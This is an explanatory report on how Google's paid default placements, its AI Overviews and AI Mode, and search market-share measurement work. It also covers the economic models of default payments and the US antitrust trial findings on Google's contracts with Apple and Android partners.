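# Google's search defaults, the spread of AI answers, and the alternatives

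## How search engines, defaults and AI answers work

Google Search is a general search engine, a service that crawls and indexes the whole web and answers queries on any subject. It handles roughly nine in ten web searches worldwide. Many people use it without having chosen it, because it is the default, the search engine a browser or device uses unless the user changes the setting. Google pays browser and phone makers tens of billions of dollars a year for that position, and a US federal court has found that its contracts with them broke antitrust law. Since 2024 Google has also placed AI-written answers above many of its results, so the default now affects which AI answers people see as well as which links.

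Several other companies have a stake in this. Apple makes the iPhone and its browser, Safari. Samsung makes phones that run Android, Google's operating system, and Mozilla makes the Firefox browser. Microsoft owns Bing, the second-largest general search engine in most countries. Smaller engines include DuckDuckGo, Brave and Ecosia. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, which can search the web. Publishers, from newspapers to hobby sites, own the pages that these services draw on, and many of them depend on visits from search engines. Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, Microsoft, DuckDuckGo, Brave and OpenAI have all filed briefs in the appeal of the US case.

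### From the address bar to the results page

Google's guidance for website owners includes the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". When someone types this into the address bar of a phone's browser, the browser sends it to the default search engine, in this case Google.

Google does most of the work of a search before anyone types a query. No central register of web pages exists, so Google has to find them with a program named Googlebot, according to its technical guide to search. In a process called crawling, Googlebot follows links from pages it has already visited to new ones, reads lists of pages that site owners submit, and downloads text, images and video. It runs each page's code in a recent version of Chrome, Google's browser, because many sites load their content that way. It does not fetch pages that owners have closed to it or pages behind a login.

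Google then analyses the pages Googlebot has fetched and stores some, but not all, of them in the search index, the copy of web pages from which an engine retrieves results. When several pages have much the same content, Google groups them and chooses one to represent the group. It also records signals such as a page's language, the country it concerns and how usable it is.

When the lawn query arrives, Google looks for matching pages in its index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Search engines also keep click-and-query data, which are records of what people searched for and which results they chose. They use these data to decide which sites to crawl, interpret misspelled queries and order the results, according to trial findings collected in the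 U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The brief is one side's argument, but most of its facts are quoted from the court's opinions.

The ranked links on the page are the organic, or unpaid, results. Google does not take money to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. Its income comes from the ads beside these results, mainly text ads and product listing ads. Text ads look much like organic results. Advertisers bid to show them against keywords, the words in a user's query, and can use them to sell almost anything. Product listing ads work only for physical goods, so a plumber or an insurer has to buy text ads.

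Most queries carry no advertisement. Google does not try to sell ads against a query about the capital of Peru, because the person asking is not about to buy anything. It sells them when the words suggest a purchase, as "best herbicides for lawns" does. The question about weeds is less clear-cut. Ads on the commercial minority of queries pay for all the others. *Market or Markets?* (Hu, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) puts Google's 2022 revenue from search advertising at $162 billion, 57.4% of the company's total.

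### Access points, defaults and contracts

A search access point is any place where a user can type a query, such as a browser's address bar, a search widget (a box on a phone's home screen), a search app or the engine's own website. Relatively few people start at the engine's website. One phone can have several access points, each with its own setting. On an iPhone, the most important default is in Safari's address bar. On an Android phone, the most important are in Chrome's address bar and the widget, and a user who changes the engine in Chrome still has Google's widget on the home screen.

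Users are free to change all this. The trial court found that they rarely do, and that many do not know a default exists.

A preinstalled app, meaning software already on the device when the buyer first switches it on, differs from a default. A phone can come with two browsers, and the user can open either, but each browser's address bar has only one default search engine. An exclusive contract is an agreement between companies that the user never sees. A phone or browser maker agrees to keep rival search engines out of some position in return for money or a software licence.

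On Android, Google combined preinstallation, default status and revenue sharing. Phone makers who wanted Google's app store signed a royalty-free licence that required them to put Google's widget on the home screen and preload Chrome and the Google Search app. Because Chrome and the widget send queries to Google, preinstalling them also made Google the default. The licence allowed phone makers to add a rival's browser or widget, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice only Samsung did. Separate agreements gave Samsung, Motorola and the big US wireless carriers a revenue share, the part of search advertising income that Google pays a distributor for sending it queries. Those agreements prohibited them from preinstalling or promoting a similar search service.

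A search default does not have to be exclusive. Google's first licence to Apple left Apple free to preload other search engines. In 2005 Google began paying Apple a share of revenue, on condition that Google be the only default in Safari. Google argues that a contract cannot be exclusive if it leaves the partner free to deal with rivals. The court held that fixing the out-of-the-box default was enough to make the deal exclusive, because the other ways of reaching users were much less efficient. It has forbidden the exclusive terms but not the payments, which came to $26.3 billion in 2021, and both sides have appealed.

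About half of US queries went through access points that these contracts covered. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default but doesn't pay for the placement.

### Ordinary results, AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

AI search is any system that retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them. Google runs two such systems inside its search engine, and people often confuse them with each other and with chatbots.

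An AI Overview is an AI-generated answer that Google places on an ordinary results page, with links to sources. To answer the lawn query, Google's model first generates several related queries, such as "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn", and runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. The ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages for these queries from the search index, and the model writes its answer from those pages. This second step is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. An AI Overview therefore depends on the same crawling and indexing as the links below it.

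AI Mode is a separate conversational search page that runs on Google's Gemini models. It also uses fan-out and grounding, but a written answer replaces the list of links, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are separate products with their own apps and websites. They now also offer web search, as Popular Science's *How to use AI Mode instead of regular Google searches* notes. A chatbot can also answer from what its model learned in training, without retrieving anything, and such an answer is not AI search.

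Of these, only the AI Overview appears without the user asking for it. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that people have to choose to use a chatbot, whereas Google puts the Overview above the ordinary results by default. An Overview appeared for about half of the real users' queries they sampled. Users can't turn off the feature, which Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes as a core part of Search. Users who want only links can select the "Web" filter after searching or add "-AI" to the query, but they have to do so again for each search.

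Users have to choose AI Mode, and Google lists three ways to open it: going to its web address, typing a question on Google's home page and tapping the AI Mode button, or tapping the same button in the Google app. Some users can also open it inside the browser, according to Google's *Use AI Mode in Chrome*. In November 2026 Google began removing the old "Google Search" button from its desktop home page and adding a sidebar of past AI searches. Pressing Enter still brings up ordinary results unless the user picks AI Mode, Mehta (2026) reported in *Google’s homepage is losing its iconic ‘Google Search’ button*. A week later the AI Mode button had become a switch between ordinary search and AI Mode, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*.

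Some AI Overviews on desktop now open at full length with a box marked "Ask anything", and typing a question there starts a session in AI Mode. Kerns (2026) noted in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that, before August 2026, the box appeared only after a click on "Show more".

AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Yet only 0.34% of US searches reached AI Mode between January and April, according to a count by the research firm SparkToro that appears in Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026). The two figures are compatible because the billion includes anyone in the world who opens AI Mode even once in a month, and such occasional use adds very little to its share of searches.

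The systems also send people to different pages. In December 2025 Grossman and colleagues put 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model with web search turned on, and recorded any AI Overview that appeared. They compared the lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either. Scores range from 0 for no shared pages to 1 for identical lists. Across the 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources, the average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. The overlap is small for three products of one company, although the comparison covered only the first page of ordinary results, so a source that Google ranked a little lower counted as missing.

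### Market shares and how they are made

The most widely quoted market shares come from Statcounter, a web analytics company. Searchlab, a marketing agency in Amsterdam, compiled its worldwide figures for October 2026:

| Search engine | All devices | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 91.05% | 77.93% | 96.35% |
| Bing | 4.8% | 15.03% | 0.61% |
| Yahoo | 1.18% | 3.32% | 0.36% |
| Yandex | 1.14% | 1.48% | 1.01% |
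| DuckDuckGo | 0.64% | 0.93% | 0.53% |

Google's share across all devices is close to its mobile share because most of the recorded visits, about seven in ten judging from the columns, come from phones. Bing is used almost entirely on desktops. It is the default in Edge, the browser that Microsoft ships with Windows, and has no comparable place on phones. Two large exceptions to the worldwide average are Russia, where Yandex leads with 70%, and China, where Baidu leads with 49%.

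Google's total share has changed little, from 92.08% in 2020 to 89.91% in 2025 and 90.49% so far in 2026. The desktop figures need more caution because Bing's worldwide desktop share jumped from 8.91% to 14.65% between August and September 2026. In the Netherlands it rose from 7.95% to 14.15%. Searchlab warns against comparing months across that break. Such a large jump in one month looks more like a change in counting than a change in habits, and the October figure of 77.93% may understate Google's desktop share.

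These numbers are shares of visits that come from search engines, not shares of searches. Statcounter's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company's code, which is on more than a million websites, records a visit when someone arrives from a search engine. It therefore misses searches that end without a click, and counts a search three times if it leads to three sites with the code. This matters more as AI answers spread, because if they lead Google's users to click less often than Bing's users do, Google's measured share falls even if nobody has left. Statcounter also does not weight its sample by population, so its worldwide figure leans towards countries where its code is common. In July 2022 the sample had 432 million page views from Turkey and 114 million from Germany. *Search Engine Market Share*, from the tracker NetMarketShare, also defines market share as a share of visits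 from search.

Hu and colleagues counted searches directly in a panel study. The survey company YouGov approached 2,000 US residents for the study, and 926 of them installed a browser extension that logged every page they loaded from August to December 2020. The researchers weighted the records to match the adult population. Google received 71.8% of searches on general search engines and Bing received 23.8%. The trial court, however, put Google's share of US queries that year at nearly 90% and Bing's at 6%.

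Differences in devices probably explain most of that gap. The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox, and the researchers compare their result with other estimates for desktop computers. The court's figure includes phones, where Google had nearly 95%. Another weakness of panels is that their members are volunteers. Those who installed the extension were slightly more likely than the others to trust Google and use it daily, which would raise Google's measured share. A few heavy users can also skew the result. Only 11.2% of the panel preferred Bing, yet it received almost a quarter of the searches.

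Google's share of the search market depends on what counts as a search engine. Google has long argued that it competes with every site that has a search box, including Amazon and Expedia, which would make its share much smaller. The court rejected this argument because such sites cannot answer queries on every subject or direct people to the rest of the web.

Chatbots make Google's share of search harder to measure. Statcounter leaves them out of its search engine shares and publishes a separate series, in which ChatGPT accounted for 51.58% of the visits that chatbots sent to websites in October 2026. Adding those visits to the search figures would change little if chatbots send few people to websites, but counting questions instead of visits could lower Google's share considerably. If people asked chatbots ten search-like questions for every hundred searches, for example, Google's 90 out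 of 100 would become 90 out of 110, or about 82%. The ten is invented because, according to Searchlab, no reliable public measurement of ChatGPT's share of all searches exists. Any real figure would also depend on which conversations count as searches, since people also use chatbots to draft letters and write code.

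## Economic theory of paying to be the default

The value of a default to Google depends on how much advertising income each query brings in. That amount is set in an auction Google runs for each search.

### The advertising auction

An advertiser bids on a keyword by stating the most it will pay for one click. In the first keyword auctions, which Overture started in 1997, the highest bidder took the top position and paid its full bid. As Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz explain in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2006), this was unstable because advertisers could change their bids at any time, so two companies that wanted the top position kept outbidding each other by a cent. In 2002 Google introduced the generalised second-price auction, in which an advertiser pays only the minimum needed to stay ahead of the next-highest bidder. If three advertisers bid $10,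 $4 and $2 for two positions, the highest bidder pays $4 per click and the second-highest pays $2.

Google also takes account of how often people click on each ad. It ranks ads by their bid multiplied by a quality score, which at first was the ad's expected click rate. For each click, an advertiser pays the next-ranked ad's bid multiplied by that ad's quality score, divided by the advertiser's own quality score.

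The table applies this rule to 1,000 searches for "best herbicides for lawns". The bids come from an example by Edelman and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. The quality score here is the number of clicks an ad would get from 100 searches in the top position. An ad in the lower position gets half as many.

| Advertiser | Bid | Quality score | Bid × score | Position | Price per click | Clicks | Income |
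|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 2 | 20 | Second | 10 ÷ 2 = $5.00 | 10 | $50 |
| B | $4 | 6 | 24 | First | 20 ÷ 6 = $3.33 | 60 | $200 |
| C | $2 | 5 | 10 | None | None | 0 | $0 |

The search engine earns $250, or 25 cents per query. B ranks above A but pays less per click, in line with the advice in Google's *About Ad Rank* that better ads often cost less. If the engine had ranked the same bids without quality scores, A would have paid $4 for each of 20 clicks and B $2 for each of 30, for a total of $140. An engine that predicts clicks well therefore earns more from the same advertisers, and it needs records of past clicks to make those predictions.

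Income also depends on how many advertisers bid. Suppose B decides that a smaller engine isn't worth advertising on. A now takes the top position and pays $5 for each of 20 clicks. C takes the lower position and, because nobody is below it, pays the reserve price, which is the minimum the engine will accept. If that is $1, C's 25 clicks bring the total to $125 per 1,000 searches, half of what the larger engine earned.

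Real prices do not follow the formula exactly. Google now runs separate auctions for the top ads and for other positions, takes the user's location and device into account, and may charge an advertiser more when it is far ahead of the next advertiser. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, reserve prices are higher for low-quality ads and for prominent positions.

Advertisers also do not always profit most by bidding what a click is worth to them. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two ad positions, where the top one gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one gets 199. An advertiser who values a click at $10 and bids that much wins the top position, pays $4 a click and makes $1,200 an hour. If it bid $3 instead, it would get the lower position, pay $2 a click and make $1,592 an hour.

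If one query in five carries ads like these and the rest carry none, the larger engine earns an average of 5 cents per query and the smaller engine earns 2.5 cents.

### What a default is worth

A default is worth to a search engine the number of extra queries it brings, times the income per query, minus the revenue share. The search engine pays that share on every query made through the access point, including those it would have received anyway.

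Take a browser whose users make a billion queries a year, and suppose that the dominant engine and a weaker rival have the average incomes just given. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Default in the browser | Queries to dominant engine | Queries to rival | Dominant engine's income | Rival's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant engine | 900 million | 100 million | $45 million | $2.5 million |
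| None, users choose | 800 million | 200 million | $40 million | $5 million |
| Rival | 600 million | 400 million | $30 million | $10 million |

If one of the two engines is going to be the default, each gets 300 million more queries by winning than by losing to the other. Those queries are worth $15 million to the dominant engine and $7.5 million to the rival, so the dominant engine wins by paying slightly more than $7.5 million. That is a revenue share of about 17% of the $45 million it earns as the default. The rival would have to pay 75% of the $10 million it would earn as the default to offer the same sum. After paying, the dominant engine is still about $7.5 million better off than if the rival had won. It could pay up to one third of its revenue before the default stopped being worthwhile.

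Both engines would gain the same number of queries from the default because nearly everyone uses one or the other. Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, conclude from this that better search results alone do not explain why Google outbids its rivals, and that the outcome depends on how much money each company can make from the default. They derive a general rule that, of two bidders, the winner is the company whose engine, as the default, gives the two companies the higher combined profit. In the example, where running an engine costs nothing, combined profit is $47.5 million with the dominant engine as default and $40 million with the rival. The rule need not hold for three or more bidders, because the default then also affects companies that are not in contention for it.

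Hovenkamp (2024) reaches the same result in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* for a dominant search engine and a weaker rival. The dominant engine has more to lose from closer competition than the rival has to gain. Economists first made this argument about patents.

The dominant engine could sometimes remain the default without paying, even in a browser it does not own, if the browser's maker thought users would resent the alternative. Suppose a court banned the dominant engine from paying for placement. The rival could still offer up to $7.5 million, but the browser's maker would turn the offer down if it expected to lose more than that by annoying customers. The dominant engine would then keep its $45 million and save the payment. Kimmelman, who criticises the US judge's refusal to impose such a ban, says the judge was concerned about this kind of windfall.

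If the browser's maker would otherwise offer users an open choice, the rival's highest bid falls to $5 million, because it would get 200 million of the queries anyway. Hovenkamp proves more generally that banning one engine from paying lowers what the other is willing to pay.

He also describes a cheaper form of protection, in which the dominant engine pays a browser's maker only for a promise not to favour any other engine. In the example, this would stop 200 million queries from moving to the rival. Keeping those queries is worth $10 million to the dominant engine, twice what the rival would pay to get them. Users could still have an open choice under such a deal, so a company that defends a paid default as a way to keep out a worse engine has to explain why it needed the default itself.

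### From queries to data and back

The calculation so far holds the quality of both engines fixed. The US government argued that defaults change quality through a feedback loop. A default brings in queries, and the company uses the resulting click-and-query data to improve its results and its predictions of which ads people will click. Better results attract more users, and more users attract more advertisers. Income per query rises, so the company can bid more for the next default. An engine that loses the default gets less data, fewer users and less income per query, so it can bid less.

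Hovenkamp's model covers part of this loop, in which more users make an engine better and a better engine attracts more users. In the model, η is the rate at which an engine's quality rises with its share of users, and t is the strength of users' personal tastes for one engine over the other. Each group of users that switches makes one engine better and the other worse, which causes another group η/t times as large to switch. If η is half of t and a default first moves 10 users, another 5 follow, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. A default that moves few users at first can therefore end up moving many. If η is as large as t, users keep switching until one engine has everybody.

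Most research finds that extra data help less and less as an engine grows. This weakens the feedback loop for the leader but can make a default more harmful, because data from the users who move would have improved the small engine more than they improve the large one. A rival that is large enough to have the data it needs for most purposes, however, loses little quality when some users leave. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimate that even Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly.

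Chen and Schwartz point out that a company learns things by serving users that it could not learn from a copy of another company's records. The company that answers a query chooses which ad to show, and it can pick one for what it will learn from the result. A rival that later receives the record sees only the outcome of that choice.

### How a default can lead to more advertising

Search engines don't charge users, so a company with market power cannot exploit that power by raising a price. In Hovenkamp's model, it raises its "ad intensity" instead. This covers anything that earns money from advertisers but is worse for users, such as more ads, more tracking or results skewed towards products that earn the company money.

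The model has two engines, one of which has better technology. Each user picks one engine, while advertisers can use both. Engine i's quality in the eyes of users is

V + ηX − hα

where V is its technology, X its share of users, α its ad intensity and h the strength of users' dislike of ads. Users also differ in taste. Hovenkamp places them along a line with an engine at each end, and an engine suits a user less the further away it is. Anyone who wants the engine that is not the default has to pay a switching cost, σ, which stands for the effort or trouble of changing.

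A default therefore works like a tax on the rival engine. The leader's users have a worse alternative, so the leader can show them more ads before they leave. The rival has to show fewer ads to keep its remaining users. Both engines choose their ad intensity and advertising prices at the same time, and in the model's equilibrium neither would gain by changing its choices.

Invented numbers show how much of the effect comes from ads. In the simplest version of the model, let t and h be 1, η be 0.5, the leader's technological advantage be 1 and the switching cost be 0.5:

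| | Leader's share | Leader's ad intensity | Rival's ad intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Leader is the default | 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 |

If neither engine had changed its advertising, the leader would have taken the whole market. The leader makes more profit by giving up some users and showing more ads to the rest. Its existing users gain 0.05 from better results but lose 0.2 to extra ads. People who stay with the rival lose 0.5 in switching costs and 0.05 in quality, and gain only 0.2 from its lighter advertising. Those who move from the rival to the leader are also worse off. Market share shifts by ten percentage points, compared with five if there were no learning from data.

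Hovenkamp proves that a default for the leader lowers consumer welfare whenever η is at most two thirds of t. Well above that level, search is close to a natural monopoly, a market that one company serves better than two, and users gain from anything that concentrates them on one engine. Advertisers gain from the leader's default in either case, because they benefit from the practices that users dislike.

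Making the weaker engine the default across the whole market also harms users, usually more than making the leader the default would, because most users prefer the leader. Making the weaker engine the default on a single small browser can help users. If Bing were the default in Firefox, Google would have to cut its ad intensity to keep Firefox users. The model assumes that Google uses the same ad intensity everywhere, so its much larger group of users on Safari would also see fewer ads. Defaults for small engines also make starting one more attractive, while defaults for the leader discourage entry and investment.

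Hovenkamp therefore doubts that it is wise to abolish all defaults, for example by requiring every browser to use a choice screen, which makes users pick a search engine from a list. He would treat defaults like exclusive contracts, lawful in moderation but not when one dominant company holds nearly all of them.

The model cannot show how large any of these effects are. It also assumes that the number of searches is fixed, so better results never lead people to search more. Its prediction that the leader outbids the laggard is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proof needs a technical assumption about advertisers' demand, and Hovenkamp defends that assumption partly on the grounds that Google does outbid its rivals.

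### When users differ in how hard they find switching

In Hovenkamp's main model, everyone has the same switching cost. Chen and Schwartz instead assume that users agree about which engine is better and differ only in how hard it is for them to switch. Their "charge" is roughly what Hovenkamp calls ad intensity.

Suppose the default engine sets its level of ads and tracking so that users find the two engines equally attractive. It keeps all its users, because none has a reason to switch. If it then adds slightly more ads and tracking, it loses only the users who hardly mind switching and earns more from everyone else. Under mild conditions, the default engine therefore gives users a worse deal than its rival does, whichever company holds that position. Even if critics are right that Google's ads and tracking outweigh its better results, they may be wrong to infer that Bing would treat users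 better as the default.

The better engine usually wins the bidding in this model too, but not always. Fewer people leave a default they like, so when the better engine is the default, the user who is indifferent between staying and leaving has a low switching cost. If low switching costs are common, many users are close to that point, and even a small increase in ads drives many of them away. Both companies then limit their ads, and their combined profit may be lower than it would be with the weaker engine as default. In that case, by the rule for two bidders, the weaker engine wins. If high switching costs are more common, the better engine wins, and users are worse off than they would have been with the weaker one. Hovenkamp's model usually has the opposite ranking, so the choice between the two defaults depends on facts about users that cannot be derived from theory.

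The two papers also seem to disagree about helping the weaker engine. Chen and Schwartz find that giving each engine the default for half of all users raises both companies' profits and harms users. The weaker engine raises its charge because it now has users of its own who find it hard to leave, and the better engine then raises its charge too. In Hovenkamp's model, no users find it especially hard to switch, and the better engine responds by cutting its ads. His favourable case also concerns a small browser, not half the market.

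In Chen and Schwartz's model, a choice screen removes switching costs, so every user picks the better engine. That engine can then charge no more than its advantage in quality is worth to users. Chen and Schwartz consider a choice screen the best policy for users in the short run, though it may leave the weaker engine with too few users to improve. People choosing a search engine don't consider that their queries would help a competitor get better. As Chen and Schwartz acknowledge, one engine wins every user only because the model assumes that all users know the quality of both engines and agree about it.

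### Efficiency arguments for the payments

One defence of the payments is that they are how search engines compete on price, so large payments are a sign of strong competition. Engines compete for a scarce position, and the browser's maker collects money that the winner would otherwise keep. In the example, a rival that earned 4 cents per query instead of 2.5 could bid $12 million, and the dominant engine would have to pay more than that.

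But the money goes to the browser's maker, while users see the ads and give up their data. In both models, users can lose even when bidding is fierce, because the winner exploits its position afterwards. Payments may also be large because a single engine earns more than two competing engines combined, so Google could offer Apple more than Apple would make from its own search engine. Hovenkamp sees nothing unusual in a company getting better terms because it might become a competitor, but he would object if Apple had also promised to limit its work on search.

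Users might get some of the money back through cheaper phones. If every additional phone brought its maker $20 in search payments, competition could push the price down by up to $20. Hovenkamp is sceptical because most sales do not change the search payments a maker receives. For instance, a customer who replaces one iPhone with another probably searches about as much as before. He also cites Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, who found no sign that phones became more expensive where choice screens replaced Google's defaults.

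The case for allowing default payments is stronger for browsers. Mozilla reportedly gets most of its revenue from Google, and a payment ban would remove the highest bidder and could also lower the other bids. Google might also have had less reason to build Chrome if it could not have made its own search engine the default there. Neither argument depends on one company holding the default almost everywhere.

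A third defence is that most people want Google, so making it the default saves them trouble. In an experiment with desktop users in the United States, Allcott and colleagues found that only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing when they had to pick. They also estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year. A browser maker that cares about its customers might therefore choose Google even if another company offered to pay more. Google may also be better at targeting ads, in which case it earns more for the same annoyance to users, and its higher bid partly reflects efficiency. These points support making Google the default, but they do not explain why a contract should keep rivals out.

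### Facts that would decide between the accounts

If few people leave Google when it stops being the default, Google may simply be better, or years of defaults may have deprived its rivals of the users and investment they needed to become good enough. Hovenkamp warns that a small effect today can be the result of earlier harm. A more useful test than counting who leaves is whether people change their minds after using another engine. If they do, search would be an experience good, a product whose quality people learn only by using it, and a default could protect Google just by keeping them from trying anything else. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a third of the Google users who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it afterwards.

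Why people stay with a default also matters. Allcott and colleagues found negligible switching costs, but they estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning they fail to reconsider a default even when they would prefer something else. Chen and Schwartz expect much of their analysis to hold if status quo bias replaces switching costs. But a population in which many people could switch easily and a third never think of it does not clearly fit either pattern they analyse.

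The account in which default payments cause harm also requires users to care about quality and ads. Otherwise a rival with better results would attract nobody, and Google would have little reason to limit ads even without its defaults. Allcott and colleagues found no clear response to either, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

The effect of Google's payments depends on what Apple, Samsung and Mozilla would do without them. If Apple would make Google the default in Safari even without payment, the payments are not what keeps Bing from being the default there. They could still be why Apple offers no choice screen and has not built a search engine.

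## What the US court record shows about Google's default contracts

Google and its distributors normally keep their contracts confidential, but they had to hand them over in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that the US government and eleven states brought in October 2020. The court combined it with a second suit by Colorado and 37 other jurisdictions. During a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta took testimony from 48 witnesses in person and another 40 by deposition, and admitted 4,598 exhibits. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), he found that Google had unlawfully maintained two monopolies, in general search and in the text ads that appear with the results.

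US law allows a company to hold a monopoly it gained through a better product, good business sense or luck. But Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on monopolies, forbids the company to keep that monopoly by shutting rivals out. The trial therefore produced evidence about what Google did and why, as well as its size.

Contracts and payment records are about the best evidence available of what companies agreed to and how much they paid. The evidence of intent is less complete because Google systematically destroyed internal messages, including for several years after it had a legal duty to keep them, and trained employees not to create evidence that regulators could use. The surviving documents may therefore understate how far Google meant to exclude rivals. The record is also old, since the two sides finished gathering evidence for the trial in June 2022, months before OpenAI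 released ChatGPT.

The trial record has much weaker evidence of what users would have done under different contracts, because Google held nearly all the important defaults throughout the period. One exception was Firefox, where Mozilla made Yahoo the default in 2014 and searches fell before it returned to Google. Google remained the default in Safari after 2005, so the court had to rely on predictions from witnesses and documents for that contract, the largest in the case. In its May 2026 appeal brief, Google mostly accepts the judge's account of the facts but disputes the legal conclusions drawn from them, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

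### The Apple agreement

Google began paying for the Safari default in 2005 because it feared that Yahoo might take its place. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked for the option to make another search engine the default and still receive a revenue share. Google refused both times. The companies signed the current version of the agreement in 2016 and renewed it in 2021 through 2026. Google paid Apple $20 billion under the agreement in 2022.

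The two refusals are strong evidence that Google was paying for exclusivity and not only for queries. If it had wanted only queries, it could have kept paying for whatever queries Apple still sent it. Instead, Google made its payments conditional on exclusivity, which raised the price for any rival that wanted a small part of Safari's traffic. For example, Google's payments for a tenth of Safari's searches would have been worth about $2 billion to Apple. But if making Bing the default for those searches had cost Apple its whole revenue share, Microsoft would have had to make up $20 billion.

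Google argues that the agreement was not exclusive, noting that it had no express exclusivity clause, that users could change the setting, and that Apple sold Bing and Yahoo places among Safari's bookmarks. Google also points out that Apple chose to give Safari a single default. An Apple executive testified that the company had considered this design carefully and used it on phones, tablets and computers.

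The U.S. Department of Justice answers that the same appeals court rejected such a narrow definition of exclusivity in its 2001 ruling against Microsoft over web browsers. That ruling treated contracts as exclusive if they made one product the default or controlled the most efficient way of reaching users. Apple's requests also weaken the argument from design. Apple may well have wanted one default at a time, but it also asked to be able to pick a different one without losing its income from Google.

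### The Android contracts

On Android, Google's main source of bargaining power was the Play Store, the app store that users expect on a phone and that other Google apps need in order to run. Phone makers could not license it without also taking Google's search widget and Chrome. Most added no rival widget or browser, because they consider it bad design to include two apps that do the same job, and the court concluded that the licence was exclusive in practice.

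The revenue-share agreements removed most of the freedom phone makers still had. A phone maker could in principle take the Play Store, decline Google's money and install a rival's search app alongside Google's, but none did. The court found that no rational company would sell a phone with Google's apps and give up the income from searches. Google made similar deals with Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile because most US buyers of Android phones get them from a carrier.

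In 2021, Google paid its distributors $26.3 billion, almost four times what it spent on everything else related to search. The payments show that Google expected to lose a great deal of business without the contracts. They do not prove that the contracts excluded anyone, because a valuable position would also be expensive under fair competition.

### Google's power over users and advertisers

The court had to decide which products compete with Google Search before it could find a monopoly. It followed a 1962 Supreme Court decision that lists practical signs of a separate market, such as whether a product has unusual uses and whether the industry treats it as distinct. Only general search engines answer queries on every subject, so the court left out sites such as Expedia that answer queries on one subject, which it called specialised vertical providers. It held that these sites complement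 general search engines more than they replace them.

Google argues on appeal that leaving specialized sites out of the market contradicts the court's own findings. Someone looking for a Japanese restaurant can use Google or the booking site OpenTable, and someone shopping for a blender can use Google or Amazon. Amazon, Booking.com and Yelp compete only for the roughly 20% of Google's queries that have commercial intent. Google built its own shopping, flight and hotel services partly in response to such sites. If the market included them, Google says, it would have no monopoly power and the case would fail.

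The government replies that Google has not challenged the underlying facts, including the finding that general search engines take extraordinary amounts of time and capital to build. Google's argument is strongest for single queries, but its contracts cover queries of all kinds. Apple was selling the default position for whatever people type into Safari's address bar, which neither OpenTable nor Amazon could have filled.

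Google had 89% of queries in the market the court defined, and rivals faced high costs, Google's famous brand and the default contracts. A large share alone does not show that a company can treat its users badly without losing them. But a 2020 Google study found that the company would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge took this as direct evidence of monopoly power, because a company with serious competitors would expect to lose customers.

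The study can be interpreted in other ways. Allcott and colleagues found no clear sign that users respond to quality, and people who hardly notice a decline would tolerate it from any search engine. Worse organic results might also push people towards the ads, which would maintain revenue even as users became less satisfied. Google cites the court's finding that specialised sites had pressed it to improve, but it had itself estimated that it would lose little money by letting quality decline.

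The evidence on advertisers is more direct. Google had 88% of the market for general search text ads. It set prices without considering what its competitors charged, and raised them profitably, often by 5% to 15% at a time. Google sold these ads by auction, but it could still change what advertisers finally paid by using what the court called "pricing knobs".

The invented auction for "best herbicides for lawns" shows how a price can rise when no bid has changed. Advertiser B came first and paid $3.33 a click, a price that depended partly on the quality score of the runner-up, A. If Google counted A's score as 2.2 instead of 2, B would still come first but would pay $3.67, or 10% more. A would pay slightly less, and Google's income from the auction would rise by about 6%.

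The court found that Google's ad product had become worse in two ways, which makes its higher prices harder to justify. According to a passage quoted in slides from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Google gave advertisers less information about the queries that triggered their ads. It also stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, so they had less control over which queries they paid for. These findings are hard to reconcile with Hovenkamp's model, in which advertisers gain when the leading search engine is the default. However, the court compared prices with a competitive level and did not observe what advertisers would have paid under different defaults.

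### Coverage, scale and investment

The court found that Google's default contracts closed half of the US search market to rivals, because they covered half of US queries. Lawyers call this foreclosure. The contracts also foreclosed 45% of the market for text ads. The court thought the foreclosure was worse because the contracts lasted for years, Google's partners could not easily end them, and the partners renewed them without seriously considering an alternative.

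Google divides the queries differently, counting 28% through Safari and Firefox, 19% from Android devices, and slightly more than half through channels that nobody had challenged. The unchallenged group must include queries made in copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, which were a fifth of the total. Google argues that the browser agreements were lawful and that the 19% from Android is too little to support the case on its own. The government says the verdict should stand even if the appeals court accepts Google's view of the browser agreements.

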